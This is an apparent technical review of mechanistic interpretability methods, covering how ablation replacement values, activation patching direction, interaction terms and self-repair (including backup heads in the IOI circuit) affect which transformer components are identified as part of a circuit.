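The replacement value can determine whether an edge belongs in a circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into the weights of a small transformer, so that the true algorithm is known. At each position in a text, their program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge runs from the input to an attention head, which uses it only to get each token's position. The code for a given position is the same in every text, so in the formula's terms the signal has a level but no contrast. Replacing the signal with the one from another text therefore preserves the position information, while replacing it with zeros destroys it.

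The ACDC researchers had used the same program to test three automated discovery methods, which failed to recover the full circuit. They defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but ran the methods with resampled values. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit by resampling and adapted two of the methods to work on edges, and all three methods then recovered it perfectly. A reader therefore has to check whether the discovered circuit and the reference circuit were based on the same replacement values before treating a mismatch between them as an error.

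The score of a fixed circuit also depends on these choices. The IOI circuit's faithfulness of 87% came from mean ablation of whole heads at specific token positions. Resampled values lowered the score, and ablating edges instead of heads raised it. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning it preferred the wrong name. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages.

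The replacement value explains only part of this spread, because ablating edges or particular positions also changes what the researcher removes. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method is part of the definition of the task. They recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, and mean ablation if it should take that decision as given and only choose the name.

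### Removing information without adding false information

A replacement can reduce a model's performance in two ways, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of what the component encoded about the current input. Spoofing happens when the replacement gives later components false information. The model may then treat the input as a different one, or combine signals that conflict in a way they never did in training. Li and Janson argue that a component's importance should reflect only deletion.

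Optimal ablation replaces a component's activity with the constant that does the least damage on average over the task. Gradient descent, starting from the mean, finds this constant. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. The expected damage from a random replacement is the average of the damage done by the constants it draws from, so it cannot be lower than the damage done by the best constant.

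Li and Janson compared the damage from several ablation methods for every head and MLP in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. They define the damage beyond that of optimal ablation as spoofing, so by their definition spoofing made up most of the damage measured with the older methods. The component rankings also differed between methods. Their rank correlation with a reference ranking, obtained by patching from sentences with other names, was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

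In the additive model with squared changes, the mean would be the best constant replacement, and resampling would do exactly twice as much damage as using the mean. The measured gaps are much wider, which suggests that later components respond nonlinearly to unusual values, though the comparison is rough because Li and Janson used a different measure of damage.

Optimal ablation measures something narrower than zero ablation, because it would give a score of zero to a component that outputs the same useful value on every input. The constant it substitutes also doesn't have to be a value that the component ever produces.

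### When zero and mean ablation disagree

An informal experiment on the open model Gemma-2-2B shows how much the replacement value can matter for one edge. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12, found a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word, and looked for the attention head it depended on. Zeroing one head reduced the feature's activity by 57%, which looked like a clear dependency. With mean ablation, the same head raised the activity by 7%, and no head in the layer changed it by more than about 14%. Ablating another head reduced a different feature's activity by about 30% under both methods, so the two don't always conflict.

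Based on the formula, a simple explanation is that the head pushes the feature up by a similar amount on every input. Zeroing would remove this push, while mean ablation would keep it. An output of exactly zero, which never occurred in training, may also have disturbed the layer's MLP. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. It covered one layer, used artificial sequences and did not include resampling.

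A more thorough comparison comes from vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, each with its own token. Some also have register tokens, which correspond to no patch and store information about the whole image. In *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) replaced the registers' activity after every layer and measured how well simple classifiers trained on the model's output could still recognise images and label their regions. The table shows the results for the small version of one model, DINOv3.

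| Replacement for the registers | Images classified correctly | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| Zeros | 25.4% | 47.6% |
| Average over many images | 62.1% | 78.6% |
| Random noise with the same mean and variance | 62.0% | 78.6% |
| Registers from other images | 62.0% | 78.6% |

Parodi and colleagues conclude that the model needs plausible activity in the registers but not the specific content for each image. Setting the registers to zero harms performance on these tasks, but the other replacements do almost no damage, even though they also remove that content. Zero ablation alone would suggest that the tasks depend on it.

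The milder replacements preserved performance even when they changed the patch activity more. In DINOv2 with registers, an older model, the cosine similarity to the original activity fell to about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction, yet performance stayed within about one percentage point. In DINOv3, the similarity was at least 0.998, so that result alone could mean that the replacements changed too little to matter. Mean ablation can also do severe damage when the content matters, as it did to the class token, which summarises the image for classification. Accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as with zeroing. The conclusion about registers holds for models with fixed weights on these tasks, and Parodi and colleagues leave open whether it would survive further training.

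### Activations that the model never produces

Patching, like zeroing, can put a network into a state that no input produces. When a researcher swaps a whole activity, the new value did occur on another input, though perhaps never alongside the rest of the current run. When the researcher swaps only part of an activity, the resulting mix of old and new values may never have occurred on any input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this for activities that fill a circle of radius r around a centre. Combining the first coordinate of the point (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the circle. The same problem arises for every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates.

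An inserted value that differs from those produced by natural inputs is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the direction of the difference. It is misleading if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but can affect the output. Grant and colleagues give an example with three hidden units, two classes, A and B, and two class B inputs. A common intervention tries to turn a class B input into class A by adding the difference between the two classes' average activities. For one of the inputs, this works through a unit that is also active for class A. For the other, it works only through a unit that is inactive on every natural input. Both interventions give the expected answer, but the second doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A.

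The same example shows that a mean can be just as unnatural as a vector of zeros. The network gives both natural class A inputs a positive score, but it gives the average of their activities a score of exactly zero, which does not count as class A.

The risk increases when researchers search for a direction to patch. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that patching along a single direction can change a model's behaviour through a dormant pathway. Suppose, for example, that an activity has two coordinates. The first is 1 on the donor and −1 on the receiver, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second is 0 on every input, but the output would respond if it changed. Swapping either coordinate, or both, has no effect. But if the researcher swaps only the part that lies along the diagonal (1, 1), the receiver moves from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes.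 The patch has combined an unused signal with a dormant one, which makes it look as if the model uses the diagonal direction.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. The preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested it by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. One method tested was distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answer. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways when these drove individual neurons beyond their normal range. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the model's own signal is strong, the share was at most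 7%.

The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. Fewer than 1% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range, and no successful patch of the whole activity did. Liu and Chen found an exception in Qwen2.5-7B. When they prevented DAS from using the main directions of variation, about 30% of its few successes on subject-verb agreement showed signs of an unnatural mechanism.

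The check behind these figures is poor at detecting unnatural combinations of activations when every neuron stays within its range. In the models with planted pathways, it caught at most 2.6% of such cases, compared with at least 80% of those that drove individual neurons out of range. Liu and Chen also did not test zero ablation, so the low rates do not apply to it.

### Detecting and avoiding unnatural states

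Liu and Chen found that discarding interventions that move an activity too far from its natural values does not work well as a safeguard. On the pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to stay closer to natural activities than those that succeeded through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough for a planted pathway to change the decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

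Their alternative repeats the intervention while holding each neuron in the later layers within the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. This method identified planted pathways well when they drove individual neurons out of range, but unreliably when only the combination of values was unnatural.

Researchers can also change how they search for a direction. Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS that keeps the patched activity close to the average of natural activities with the intended properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the patched activities closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate. However, the penalty reduces all departures from natural activity, not only the harmful ones. They also recommend testing an intervention in varied contexts, since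 a departure that has no effect in one context can change the answer in another.

Liu and Chen instead penalise unnatural activity in the layers after the intervention. When the planted pathways drove individual neurons out of range, this penalty cut the share of successes that ran mainly through those pathways from at least 98% to under 5% on the pronoun task in GPT-2 small. The overall success rate fell from 94–98% to just under 90%. But when they also barred the search from the directions the model naturally uses, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways.

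## Why do breaking and restoring a behaviour point to different components?

Noising and denoising give different results only when one component's effect depends on the state of the others. This is easiest to see in circuits that work like logic gates.

### AND and OR structures

Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit in which two sending components feed a receiver, and only the receiver connects to the output. In an AND structure, the receiver needs both senders. Noising any of the three components breaks the behaviour, so one noising sweep finds them all. Denoising a single sender restores nothing because the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds only the receiver. In an OR structure, either sender is enough, so denoising one restores the behaviour, while noising one has no effect if the other still works. The five-component network with output Y = A·B + (C + D − C·D) + E contains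 both structures, since A and B form an AND, and C and D form an OR. In real transformers, Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND structures where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures where heads work in parallel, as a head and its backup do.

Another of their invented circuits completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and the vectors for both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because copying "Nobel" to the position of a random word does not activate it. Restoring the neuron works because its clean activity already contains the result of the earlier steps. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore interpret successful denoising as finding a cross-section of the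 circuit, which can leave out the components that come before it.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) add the ADDER structure, in which the receiver sums its inputs and both noising and denoising find every sender. They therefore classify an edge as AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both. In circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the AND edges into a receiver typically came from heads with different jobs, while the OR edges came almost exclusively from heads with the same job. One would expect this if heads with different jobs all have to work and heads with the same job can replace each other.

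As a check, Chen and colleagues removed either one or two edges into the same receiver. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did clearly more damage than removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but this was partly to be expected, because the OR edges are the ones that noising had failed to detect.

The sorting also depends on the number of edges in each circuit. If the noising circuit is much larger, some ADDER edges will appear only there and look like AND edges, so Chen and colleagues compare circuits of equal size. The proportions also vary with the discovery method, so the counts are not a good guide to how common each structure is in the model. Greedy searches such as ACDC gave nearly equal numbers of the three types, while methods that train masks gave far more ADDER edges.

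### The interaction term

Gates are a special case of a result by Vaidvanathan and colleagues. Let a be the clean input, a′ the corrupted input and M the component. Combining each input with each of the two possible activities of M gives four outputs.

| Output | Input to the model | Activity of M |
|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | Clean | Clean |
| Y(a, M(a′)) | Clean | Corrupted (noising) |
| Y(a′, M(a)) | Corrupted | Clean (denoising) |
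| Y(a′) | Corrupted | Corrupted |

Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE):

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Both compare a clean M with a corrupted M. The NIE does so while the rest of the model processes the clean prompt, and the PIE does so while the rest processes the corrupted one. Their difference is the interaction (INT):

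INT = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

Therefore, NIE = PIE + INT. A positive interaction means the component's effect is more positive when the rest of the model is in its clean state, and a negative interaction means it is less positive. Each structure in the table has two inputs, which are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The table applies the definitions to one of them.

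| Structure | Y(a) | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′, M(a)) | Y(a′) | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The formula comes from medical statistics, where a is an exposure such as a drug and M is something the drug changes in the body. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same four-term expression under the name mediated interaction. The names of the effects vary between papers. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who proposed the NIE in 2001, defined it against the background of a′, so his NIE is what Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the PIE.

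*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises the habit of calling a set of components "the mechanism" just because patching it changes the behaviour. Other sets might work equally well, and the behaviour might survive without this one. The paper supports testing in both directions as a practical step, and adds that a claim of necessity has to specify what stays fixed. In the OR structure, for example, neither input is necessary while the other is clean, but each becomes necessary once the other is corrupted.

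### When the interaction disappears

Every component in a transformer has a bypass, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues define as everything that reaches the residual stream without going through that component. For an attention head, the bypass consists of the existing stream and the other heads in the layer. The outputs of the component and its bypass are added together in the stream, so any interaction between them must come from how later layers process the sum.

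The same sum can produce all three structures, depending on how the later layers respond to it. Let m be the component's contribution and b the bypass's contribution, each 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run. If the later layers output m + b, the structure is an ADDER. If they respond only to the part of the sum above 1, the output is 1 when both contributions are present and 0 otherwise, which is an AND. If they cap the sum at 1, either contribution alone gives an output of 1, which is an OR. A response that bends upwards gives a positive interaction, and one that levels off gives a negative interaction.

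Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the general version. If δ_M is the change in the component's output between the prompts, and δ_B is the change in the bypass, then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the average curvature of the later computation (its matrix of second derivatives) over the region between the four runs. Suppose, for instance, that the output is (m + b)² and that both contributions start at 0. The interaction is (δ_M + δ_B)² − δ_M² − δ_B² = 2δ_Mδ_B, and 2 is the second derivative of the square.

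The interaction is therefore zero if the component or its bypass is the same on both prompts. It is also zero if the later computation is affine, meaning its output is a constant plus a weighted sum of its inputs. An affine function has no curvature, so a change in the component has the same effect whatever the bypass contributes. This is why most transformers compiled from written programs show no interaction.

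With curvature, the interaction tends to grow with the distance between the prompts. In the squared example, halving both changes cuts it to a quarter. In a real model the curvature varies from place to place, so the formula limits the interaction's size but does not guarantee steady growth. Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked this on six IOI heads by moving each head's patched activity gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one. Only δ_M was changing, and the size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, consistent with the formula for constant curvature.

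The result also accounts for the assumption of no interaction in Vig and colleagues' early framework for patching. They had found that the two effects were nearly equal for attention heads on one set of sentences. The prompts in that test differed by a single pronoun, which would keep δ_M and δ_B small.

### How far the two rankings diverge

Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads in several models by average NIE and by average PIE, then computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word between singular and plural. On IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it contained three unrelated names. It was 0.603 on a gender-bias task and 0.513 on a year-completion task. The lowest correlations were in larger models, with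 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for year completion in GPT-2 XL.

The two IOI figures are the best evidence that the choice of prompt matters, because the model and the task stay the same, whereas between tasks the circuits differ as well as the prompts. A correlation over all heads weights a reordering of unimportant heads as much as a reordering of important ones, so the practical consequences depend on which heads change position.

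### Which heads each direction misses

Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the rankings with the known IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts. When Wang and colleagues found the circuit, they ablated heads by replacing their activity with averages. An average does not come from any single input, so there is no corrupted run to denoise, and the PIE and INT are undefined. Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore paired each sentence with a corrupted prompt that had the same wording but three unrelated names.

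The table shows selected heads, where L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9. Effects are measured in logit difference, and ranks run from the most positive effect (1) to the most negative (144).

| Head | Group | PIE (denoising) | Rank | INT | NIE (noising) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 1 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | 2 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 142 |
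| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | 4 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 20 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | 12 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 128 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 133 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 19 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 63 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 5 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 62 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 7 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 144 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 |

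Noising understates the effect of heads that write the answer. L9H9 has the largest effect of any head under denoising, but corrupting it in the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, about a ninth of its denoising effect. Corrupting L9H6 even improves the logit difference. Four backup heads that behave like name movers rank between 4th and 12th under denoising, but between 15th and 128th under noising.

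Some of these drops in rank matter less than they seem. Three of the four backup heads rank 15th, 20th and 21st, so a researcher who kept the top 26 heads, the size of the known circuit, would lose only the fourth, L9H0. L9H6 falls to rank 142 because the ranking takes sign into account. By absolute size, its noising effect would rank ninth, so the head would stay on the map, but with a harmful role.

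Denoising misses heads that act through other heads. Noising ranks all nine of the circuit's duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, while denoising ranks only L5H5 that high, with an effect of just 0.020. L8H6, the S-inhibition head that noising ranks first, is 133rd under denoising.

These nine heads detect that a name has been repeated and where. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that the corrupted prompt repeats no name, so this mechanism has no repetition to act on. The output measure is another obstacle because it compares the logits of "Mary" and "John", neither of which appears in the corrupted prompt. Restoring a name mover can introduce "Mary" directly, but restoring a head that steers attention can only steer it among the unrelated names.

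The PIE also varies so much across prompt pairs that, for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, its standard deviation exceeds the size of its mean. With 1,000 pairs the means are still precise, but a single pair could give a quite different ranking.

Most published circuits come from noising, which Vaidvanathan et al. and Chen et al. both describe as the usual choice. Those circuits therefore probably underrepresent components whose function other components can perform.

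### How the corrupted prompt decides which heads are visible

Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts, so each corruption traces different properties. Heimersheim and Nanda list these properties for an IOI sentence, and the table applies their list to "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes |
|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is the answer, but not its position |
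| Mary and John … Mary | Which name is the answer, and its position |
| Mary and John … Alice | Whether any name repeats |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All the names, and whether any repeats |

In the first row, the two names are swapped throughout, so the second name is the repeated one in both prompts. A head that encodes only the position of the repetition has the same activity on both, and patching it has no effect in either direction. This probably explains why Vaidvanathan and colleagues find that noising with swapped names leaves all four induction heads outside the top 26, even though one of them, L5H5, ranks second under noising when the names are unrelated. Noising and denoising can both miss the same heads, so their close agreement on swapped names (0.919) doesn't show that either ranking is complete.

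The choice of corrupted prompt can also change whether denoising detects an AND structure. Suppose the corrupted prompt for the "Nobel Peace" circuit replaces only "Nobel" with a random word. "Peace" is still in place, so restoring the head alone is enough to activate the neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using such partial corruptions to work out which component depends on which word.

For exploration, they recommend prompts that differ only slightly. Small differences make it easier to tell what each component tracks. They also increase the usually low sensitivity of denoising and reduce the usually high sensitivity of noising. One reason, given by the interaction formula, is that smaller differences tend to bring the two measures closer together. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

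Swapping names can also make denoising results misleading. The corrupted run strongly favours the wrong name, so a patch that merely damages the model and evens out the two names' logits raises the logit difference, which can look like partial restoration. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately to see whether the right name's logit rose or the wrong name's fell.

### The same sign can come from different relationships

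Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that reading every positive interaction as an AND and every negative one as an OR leads to errors in the IOI circuit.

The induction heads and the negative name movers both have positive interactions. The induction heads help the model, but how much they help depends on later heads that use their signal, which fits the AND reading. The negative name movers push towards the wrong answer in both runs, and their interaction is positive because they do less harm in the clean run. L10H7, for example, lowers the logit difference by 1.614 in the corrupted run and by 1.249 in the clean one, so the behaviour doesn't need it even though its interaction is positive.

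Negative interactions are equally ambiguous. Each interaction compares a component with the entire rest of the model, so its sign does not identify which other components are responsible. For example, the four backup heads that resemble name movers all have negative interactions, which suggests that they duplicate the name movers' work. If so, each should matter more once the name movers are removed, but three of the four have about the same effect either way.

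Sorting components by whether they are found in each direction has a different weakness, because it ignores the size of the effect. If a researcher applied Chen and colleagues' rule to heads and kept the top 26 from each ranking, L9H9 and L5H5 would be in both lists and count as ADDER. But a true ADDER has no interaction, while L9H9 has an interaction of −2.281 and L5H5 has one of 1.062.

### Should researchers remove the interaction or report it?

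Removing interactions would make a map easier to use, because each component would then have an effect of its own. Vaidvanathan and colleagues accept that a truly modular description would have to explain and control for interactions. Denoising avoids the interaction term, since the PIE does not contain it, but ranking by the PIE excludes eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name. Choosing very similar prompts shrinks the interaction, but also makes the induction heads drop out. The only methods guaranteed to control for interactions search through combinations of components, which is impractical in large models.

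Averaging the two directions would assign half of the interaction to the component. Each input to an AND or OR gate would then score 0.5. All of them would appear on the map, but the score would no longer distinguish a component that works only with the others from one that the others can replace.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prefer to report the interaction as a finding. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that it is distinct from pure mediation and can have medical meaning. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite a study of the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in which alcohol appeared to promote infection in younger people and protect against it in older ones. A single figure for the effect of alcohol would hide this difference, much as a single patching score hides the difference between L9H9's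 two effects.

The case for reporting the interaction is stronger than the case for removing it, at least for building maps, because each way of removing it loses components that the behaviour is known to use. Measuring it also takes only one extra patched run per component on each pair of prompts, because Y(a) and Y(a′) are the same for every component. When a component's interaction is large, noising and denoising will give different results for it.

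The value is harder to interpret because it depends on the corrupted prompt as well as the component. The interpretation also relies on earlier work that sorted the heads in the IOI circuit into groups with distinct functions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues caution that when a function is spread across many components, the interactions could mix several relationships and be hard to interpret. A value near zero also does not rule out a hidden dependency. The backup head L11H2 has an interaction of only 0.002, yet ablating the name movers switches it from harming the task to helping it.

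## Which dependencies appear only after another component is removed?

In the five-component network, with output Y = A·B + (C + D − C·D) + E, removing either C or D from the clean run has no effect while the other is present, but lowers the output by 1 once the other is gone. A noising or ablation sweep that tests one component at a time therefore detects neither.

Similarly, in trained language models, later components often offset part of the loss after an ablation. One source of this self-repair is a backup component, which has little effect until another component is removed and then performs that component's function.

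### Overdetermination and preemption

Mueller describes two situations in which ablating one component at a time misses a cause. One is overdetermination, where several causes act at once and each is enough by itself. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one at a time finds no cause. C and D are related in this way. Two neurons could also be related this way if they feed a component whose response levels off and either neuron alone brings it close to its maximum.

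In preemption, one cause produces an effect before another cause can. For example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle that Billy's rock would have broken a moment later. A network with output C + D has this structure if D is 0 when C is 1 and rises to 1 when C falls to 0. Removing C therefore changes D's activity, whereas in the five-component network it changes only D's importance.

Preemption is easier to map than overdetermination, because a researcher can ablate a known component and look for others that start to matter. This works only if the first component was detectable, and a backup that compensates completely would hide both. With overdetermination, researchers have no known component to start from, and testing every combination is impractical. Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had found preemption in large language models but had not yet confirmed a case of simultaneous overdetermination.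 He expected that causes of the same effect would usually add up, so that each one's contribution could be measured.

Mueller objects to accepting a few missing components in exchange for a fast search, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The search would then keep missing the same kinds of component.

### The Hydra effect

The backup name movers in the IOI circuit were an early example of self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. They measured each layer's importance both by its direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer and by how much that logit fell under resample ablation of the layer. They calculated the direct contribution by applying the model's final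 output step to that layer's output alone.

For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer did less damage than losing its direct contribution alone would, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 led attention layer 20 to contribute more, while the other attention layers barely changed. This compensation, called the Hydra effect after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, was only partial.

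Several late MLPs had been lowering the logit of the preferred answer, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that supported the answer was removed, so some of the repair happened without a replacement. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so could encourage backups. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary training text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct contribution to it. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to that logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many late-layer heads showed self-repair in models of several sizes and families. It was incomplete on average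 and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the correct token's logit rose when a helpful head was ablated.

### Repair by the normalisation layer

Rushing and Nanda estimate that possibly 30% of this self-repair comes from the final normalisation layer. Before the model computes its logits, this layer divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Ablating a useful head tends to shorten the stream, so the divisor falls to a smaller value S′ and every remaining contribution grows. If only the normalisation layer comes after the head, the change in the right token's logit is

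Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE,

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct contribution. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution.

The replacement value affects how often the divisor shrinks. Rushing and Nanda examined one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even where the head's own contribution to it was positive.

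After a head is ablated, normalisation amplifies everything left in the residual stream, so the resulting repair is not evidence of an edge from that head to any particular backup. To find backups, a researcher has to measure how much the ablation changes each candidate's own effect.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, a preprint, propose a method that does this. The researcher supplies a primary set, meaning the components to remove first, and the method ranks all the others by how much their importance grows:

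1. Run the intact model and save its logits.
2. Ablate each candidate alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and save the new logits.
4. Ablate the primary set together with each candidate, and record the change relative to step 3.
5. Subtract the size of the candidate's effect in step 2 from the size of its effect in step 4.

To measure the size of an effect, Gong and colleagues use all the logits and not only those of two chosen answers. If v_i is the change in token i's logit and p_i is that token's probability in the intact model, the size is

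Σ_i p_i (v_i − v̄)²,

averaged over prompts, where v̄ is the probability-weighted mean of the changes. Subtracting v̄ discards any shift that all logits share, because such a shift leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The five-component network has a single output, Y, so the squared change in Y can serve as the effect size. With C as the primary set, D has an effect of 0 before C is removed and 1 afterward, so it scores 1² − 0² = 1. A, B and E each have an effect of 1 both before and after, so they score 0. The score thus separates components that become important after C's removal from those that were already important.

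### Why single-component measurements can miss a backup

Gong and colleagues use a constructed example to prove that a completely dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant component in the intact model. Their example has the same form as C and D. The bracketed term C + D − C·D can be rewritten as C + (1 − C)·D, so D's contribution depends on C being absent. In the intact model, D can therefore look the same as a component F that also has an activity of 1 but is connected to nothing.

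| Measurement | D | F |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in the clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient of the output in the clean run | 1 − C = 0 | 0 |
| Effect of ablating it alone | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of ablating it after C | 1 | 0 |

Any score calculated from the first three rows must give D and F the same value, because their measurements in those rows are identical.

The result covers only these three measurements on the clean prompt. Denoising finds D because it inserts D's clean activity into a run where C is corrupted. Real backups may also be partly active, or may resemble the primary components in other ways. In the IOI circuit, Gong and colleagues identified the backups almost as well without ablation, by checking which heads tend to be active together with the name movers.

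### Interactions of every order

The change in a candidate's effect can be written as a sum of interactions. Let δ(M) be the drop in the output after ablating the set M. For a candidate u and one removed component s, the interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects leave unexplained:

I(u, s) = δ(u, s) − δ(u) − δ(s).

Once s is removed, the effect of u is δ(u, s) − δ(s), which equals δ(u) + I(u, s). For D and C, this is 0 + 1 = 1.

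With two removed components, s and t, there are four terms:

effect of u after removing s and t = δ(u) + I(u, s) + I(u, t) + I(u, s, t).

The last term is what remains of the three-way effect after subtracting the single effects and pairwise interactions. Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of s, t and u is active. Ablating any one or two of them leaves the output unchanged, so every single effect and pairwise interaction is 0. Ablating all three lowers the output by 1, so I(u, s, t) = 1, a dependency that a search over pairs would miss.

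Gong and colleagues prove that, for a primary set of any size, the change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with members of the set, from pairs upwards. Conditional co-ablation measures this sum without calculating each term, so the number of runs grows linearly with the number of candidates. The method does not identify which members of the set are responsible, and interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

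### Recovering the IOI backups

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the IOI circuit, using zero ablation and taking the three name movers as the primary set. The eight known backup name movers among the 141 remaining heads served as the ground truth. The intact model's mean logit difference was 2.57.

| Ablated heads | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
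| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the three name mover heads, which write the answer, lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, because the rest of the model compensates. The direct contribution of the eight backup heads to the logit difference rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The contribution of the other 133 heads rose by about as much, from −0.77 to 0.39, so the backups account for only about half of the increase. The negative name movers probably explain some of the rest, because at least one of them, L10H7, stops opposing the right answer once the name movers are removed.

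The study measures how well each ranking recovers the backups by the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking gives 0.5. The table compares rankings by a head's importance in the intact model, its importance after removal of the name movers, and the difference between the two. AtP* GradDrop is a variant of attribution patching designed to reduce errors from effects that cancel.

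| Measurement | Intact model | Name movers removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP* GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

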